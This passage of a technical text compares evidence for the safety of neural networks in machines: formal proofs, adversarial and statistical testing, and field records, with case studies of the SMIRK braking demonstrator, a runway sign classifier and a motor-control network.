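They also differ in scale, cost and timing. The last column gives a result for the small network or its cart:

| Evidence | Largest systems so far | Cost | Life-cycle stage | Small network |
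|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Usually a few million parameters; 138 million for single-pixel changes | Seconds to about 20 minutes per property | Design to validation | Reports the obstacle for any drift below 0.15 |
| Adversarial testing | Networks of any size, and commercial cars | Low if automated, high for adaptive attacks | Verification and validation | Misses the obstacle at (0.5, 0.14) |
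| Statistical testing | Networks of any size | Under a minute per input, up to years of driving | Verification to operation | Misses 3.125% with uniform noise of up to 0.16 |
| Tests on the target chip | Complete devices | Moderate on a bench, high in a particle beam | Deployment | Tolerates a drift of 0.1477 with steps of 1/128 |
| Tests of the whole machine | Complete cars | Low in simulation, high on a track | Validation and deployment | Cart crashes on up to 18.75% of approaches on a wet floor |
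| Records from use | Fleets of millions of cars | Years, with the public exposed | Operation to retirement | Monitor overlooks a dirty sensor 11% of the time if errors last |

The first three results for the small network all follow from its needing x2 to be above 0.15, but the crashes on the wet floor depend on the brakes. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic review of certification methods for machine learning that concluded no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

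### Proved accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers who train networks to be easy to verify often run a verifier and an attack on the same network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on unaltered images, the share of images for which α,β-CROWN proves robustness, and accuracy under AutoAttack. The network's true accuracy under perturbation lies between the last two figures if both use the same images and the same ε.

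The gap was only 0.4 percentage points for one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard. For the classifier that Ladner and colleagues verified at ε = 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, so the true figure could be up to 6.6 points above the proved one.

At ε = 8/255, the verifiable design had a proved accuracy of 35.5 per cent, while the best network on the leaderboard scored 73.7 per cent under attack. These are different networks, so the 38-point difference does not measure how much the verifier underestimates robustness. A manufacturer choosing between them would have to decide whether the higher score is worth the risk that a new attack could lower it, since no attack of this size can lower the proved accuracy.

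Some comparisons also mix different kinds of perturbation. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) found that accuracy under attack was markedly higher than certified accuracy for small changes, and that the gap widened for large ones. But its certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean size over the whole image, while its attacks limit the change to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certificate with a radius of 2.0 covers changes of about 9/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 1.3/255 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

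The percentage of images proved robust can also mislead when developers use the test images to choose training settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared this practice with choosing settings on a separate set of images. Using the test images almost always made the results look better, and the paper concludes that earlier published results are substantially inflated. Each proof still holds for its own image, but applying the percentage to new images is a statistical inference that requires test images that played no part in development.

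### Rare failures that are easy to find

A network can also have a tiny failure probability even when a counterexample is known. Webb and colleagues found that random sampling missed violations of some properties that formal verifiers had shown to be false.

A network can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation. Suppose a network adds up the 786,432 values of the landing system's camera image, each multiplied by +w or −w, and changes its decision if the sum falls by 7,864·w·ε. An attacker can cause this by changing every value by ε/100 in the harmful direction, which FGSM finds in one step. If independent uniform noise of up to ε, a hundred times the attacker's change, is added to every value instead, the sum has a standard deviation of 512·w·ε. Changing the decision would then take a fall of more than 15 standard deviations, which has a probability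 below 10⁻⁵⁰.

Random sampling can find no misclassified inputs in a network where a gradient-based attack finds some, and both results can be correct. The misclassified inputs may make up such a small share of the permitted perturbations that random samples almost never include one, while the attack uses the gradient to find them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a spectrum of definitions in which worst-case robustness allows no misclassified perturbations and probabilistic robustness allows a small proportion. A network can therefore fail the worst-case definition and pass the probabilistic one by a wide margin.

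### The safety case for SMIRK

None of these figures shows that a machine is safe enough. Engineers make that case in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 pieces of evidence in six stages.

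SMIRK's radar first reports an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector rejects objects that look unlike the training data, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes if all of these checks pass.

The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the driver could not counteract. The team kept the domain of use very small: country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on three simulated people who had not appeared in its training data:

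| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

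The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector brought them within the limit, from 330 to 23, but increased missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

The results for separate groups show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the only adult man in the test data, a construction worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether. The overall figure of 3.2 per cent is well within the limit and does not reveal this weakness.

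The last row of the table has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The requirement allows 1 per cent of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but the test results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's rate of 2.3 per cent meets only the 3 per cent limit.

For the system-level tests, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hardly slowed before impact. The car had about a second to brake, so this result needs an explanation. Both runs still met the requirement, which covers only when SMIRK brakes. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker.

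Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence of safety within this domain, but they also acknowledge considerable doubts. All the evidence comes from a simulator whose scenes vary little and whose pedestrians all have the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they turned it off for objects within 10 metres.

Like the automotive standard they followed, they also left out deliberate attacks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, argue that neither a safety analysis nor a security analysis covers every way such a network can fail, and propose doing both together.

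SMIRK's safety case is more convincing as a worked example than as evidence that the system is safe. Its great advantage is that outsiders can check it, and few commercial safety cases are likely to be as open. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who contributed what.

### Two networks for runway signs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) rely more on system design than on measurements of the network. Their system reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Aviation software is graded by design assurance level, with A the most demanding. A version that only informs the pilot needs level D, but the team aimed for level C, which would allow the system to warn the crew or brake if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

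They used two networks with different structures, programmed in different languages by different people and trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor passes on an answer only if both networks name the same sign and agree closely enough on its position. The team set the agreement threshold so that the system would answer more than 95 per cent of the time. They argue that, with this arrangement, each network needs to meet only level D.

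Level C adds 23 relevant objectives to those for level D. The team met 14 of them directly. They met another four for the trained networks but not for the program on the aircraft's hardware. They justified the other five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. Most of those five concern test coverage or tracing each part of the software to a requirement, neither of which works well for neural networks.

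The argument therefore depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake, because if both overlook a sign, they still agree. The paper supports their independence with differences in how the team built them and data on how closely their answers match, but not with a count of shared mistakes. It also leaves robustness analysis to future work. The data is sparse in places. One summary lists only 48 images with snow, and even a perfect score on 48 independent images would be compatible with a failure rate of 6 per cent.

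### Replacing a motor sensor

In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, study a network with far fewer inputs. The network calculates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a physical sensor. They recommend an Infineon chip for such work, so their praise for it is partly advertising, but they have less reason to exaggerate the weaknesses they report.

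Their best idea is to base the limit for angle errors on how those errors affect the motor's speed, which they simulated before setting a conservative limit of 3 degrees. They then disturbed the network's inputs with noise, gain errors and constant offsets, sized from sensor specifications, and required at least 95 per cent of the calculated angles to stay within the limit. The network passed for noise, gain errors and brief faults, but constant offsets could push it outside the limit.

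The result for brief faults is weak evidence because the faults affected only about 1 per cent of the data. A network that was accurate on the rest would have passed even if it had got every affected value wrong.

In simulation, converting the network for the chip added a typical error of roughly 0.1 degrees, compared with an allowance of 1 degree. The team also tried four out-of-distribution detectors, but none worked for every disturbance. For constant offsets, one of the disturbances that the network handled worst, the best detector flagged only about 65 per cent of inputs at the largest offset tested. The paper reports no formal proof and no search for worst-case inputs, although a network with so few input signals seems a good candidate for both.

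### Can development evidence shorten testing?

These three cases present different kinds of evidence side by side and leave it to the reader to judge how much they establish together. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, combine them numerically, using a technique called conservative Bayesian inference. From proofs and other development evidence, an assessor first states a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most p₀. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that it is at most a less demanding value p becomes at least

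C = θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula is conservative because it assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's statement. In that case, the failure probability is exactly p₀ if the assessor is right and just above p if the assessor is wrong, where testing is least likely to reveal the mistake.

Suppose p₀ is one in 100,000 and p is one in 10,000. An assessor whose starting confidence, θ, is 90 per cent needs about 8,300 tests without a failure to reach 95 per cent. Starting at 50 per cent takes about 32,700 tests, and starting at 10 per cent takes about 57,100. Strong development evidence can therefore remove the need for most of the testing, but how much depends on the choice of θ. Zhao and colleagues offer only an initial idea of how to derive θ from proofs and other development work. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the operational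 profile does not change.

### Do the methods share a blind spot?

Combining methods helps less if they share a source of error. Suppose a proof, an attack and a set of random tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if all three use the same description of the domain of use, and there is also a 5 per cent chance that it omits the condition that triggers the flaw, that figure rises to about 5.1 per cent. Adding ten more methods that use the same description could not bring it below 5 per cent.

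The runway sign system has this problem. Its data requirements specify the same three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk) for both networks, but not night. Both networks might misread a brightly lit sign in the dark, and the monitor would detect the error only if their readings differed. SMIRK's training images, test images and test scenarios all came from one simulator and one description of the domain.

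Collecting independent data only partly solves the problem. Using two flight simulators makes it less likely that both networks will depend on the same quirk in the graphics, but both data sets could still lack night scenes because they were created from the same list of conditions. Recordings of ordinary operation are better for finding omissions, since they can include conditions that nobody thought to list.

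Using several methods helps if their assumptions differ. A proof and an attack that both cover a drift of 0.14 around (0.5, 0.3) will both indicate that the small network is safe. If dirt has already lowered the second reading to 0.2, the network tolerates a further drift of only 0.05, and neither method will reveal this. Driving the cart around a dusty warehouse might reveal it, even if nobody had listed dust as a hazard.

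A backup can protect the machine when the network is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a design in which a simpler classifier, small enough to verify, takes over when the main one has low confidence. But they warn that a hard input is likely to make both channels of a redundant system fail.

Christensen and colleagues removed disagreement between the network and its specification in simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance systems. They compared their networks with the original table of advice at every point on a grid, and stored the table's advice wherever a network differed from it, which was at 0.35 per cent of points for horizontal advice and 2.23 per cent for vertical advice. The combined system always matches the table at the grid points, and between grid points it uses the advice for the nearest one. It will also reproduce any bad advice in the table.

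The strongest reply to the objection is to add a conventional safety monitor that limits what the network can make the machine do. For the cart, this could be a device that limits its speed to 2.5 metres a second, half the original speed. Even with a dirty second sensor and the worst noise, the network always reports the wall by the time the cart is 7.75 metres away. At the lower speed, the cart can stop within 7.5 metres even if a slippery floor reduces its braking to a quarter of normal. The speed limit provides this protection even if the engineer didn't foresee dirt or water.

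The limit makes every trip take twice as long. It also helps only if the sensors detect the wall, which they might not if it is glass, so the cart should have a bumper switch as well.
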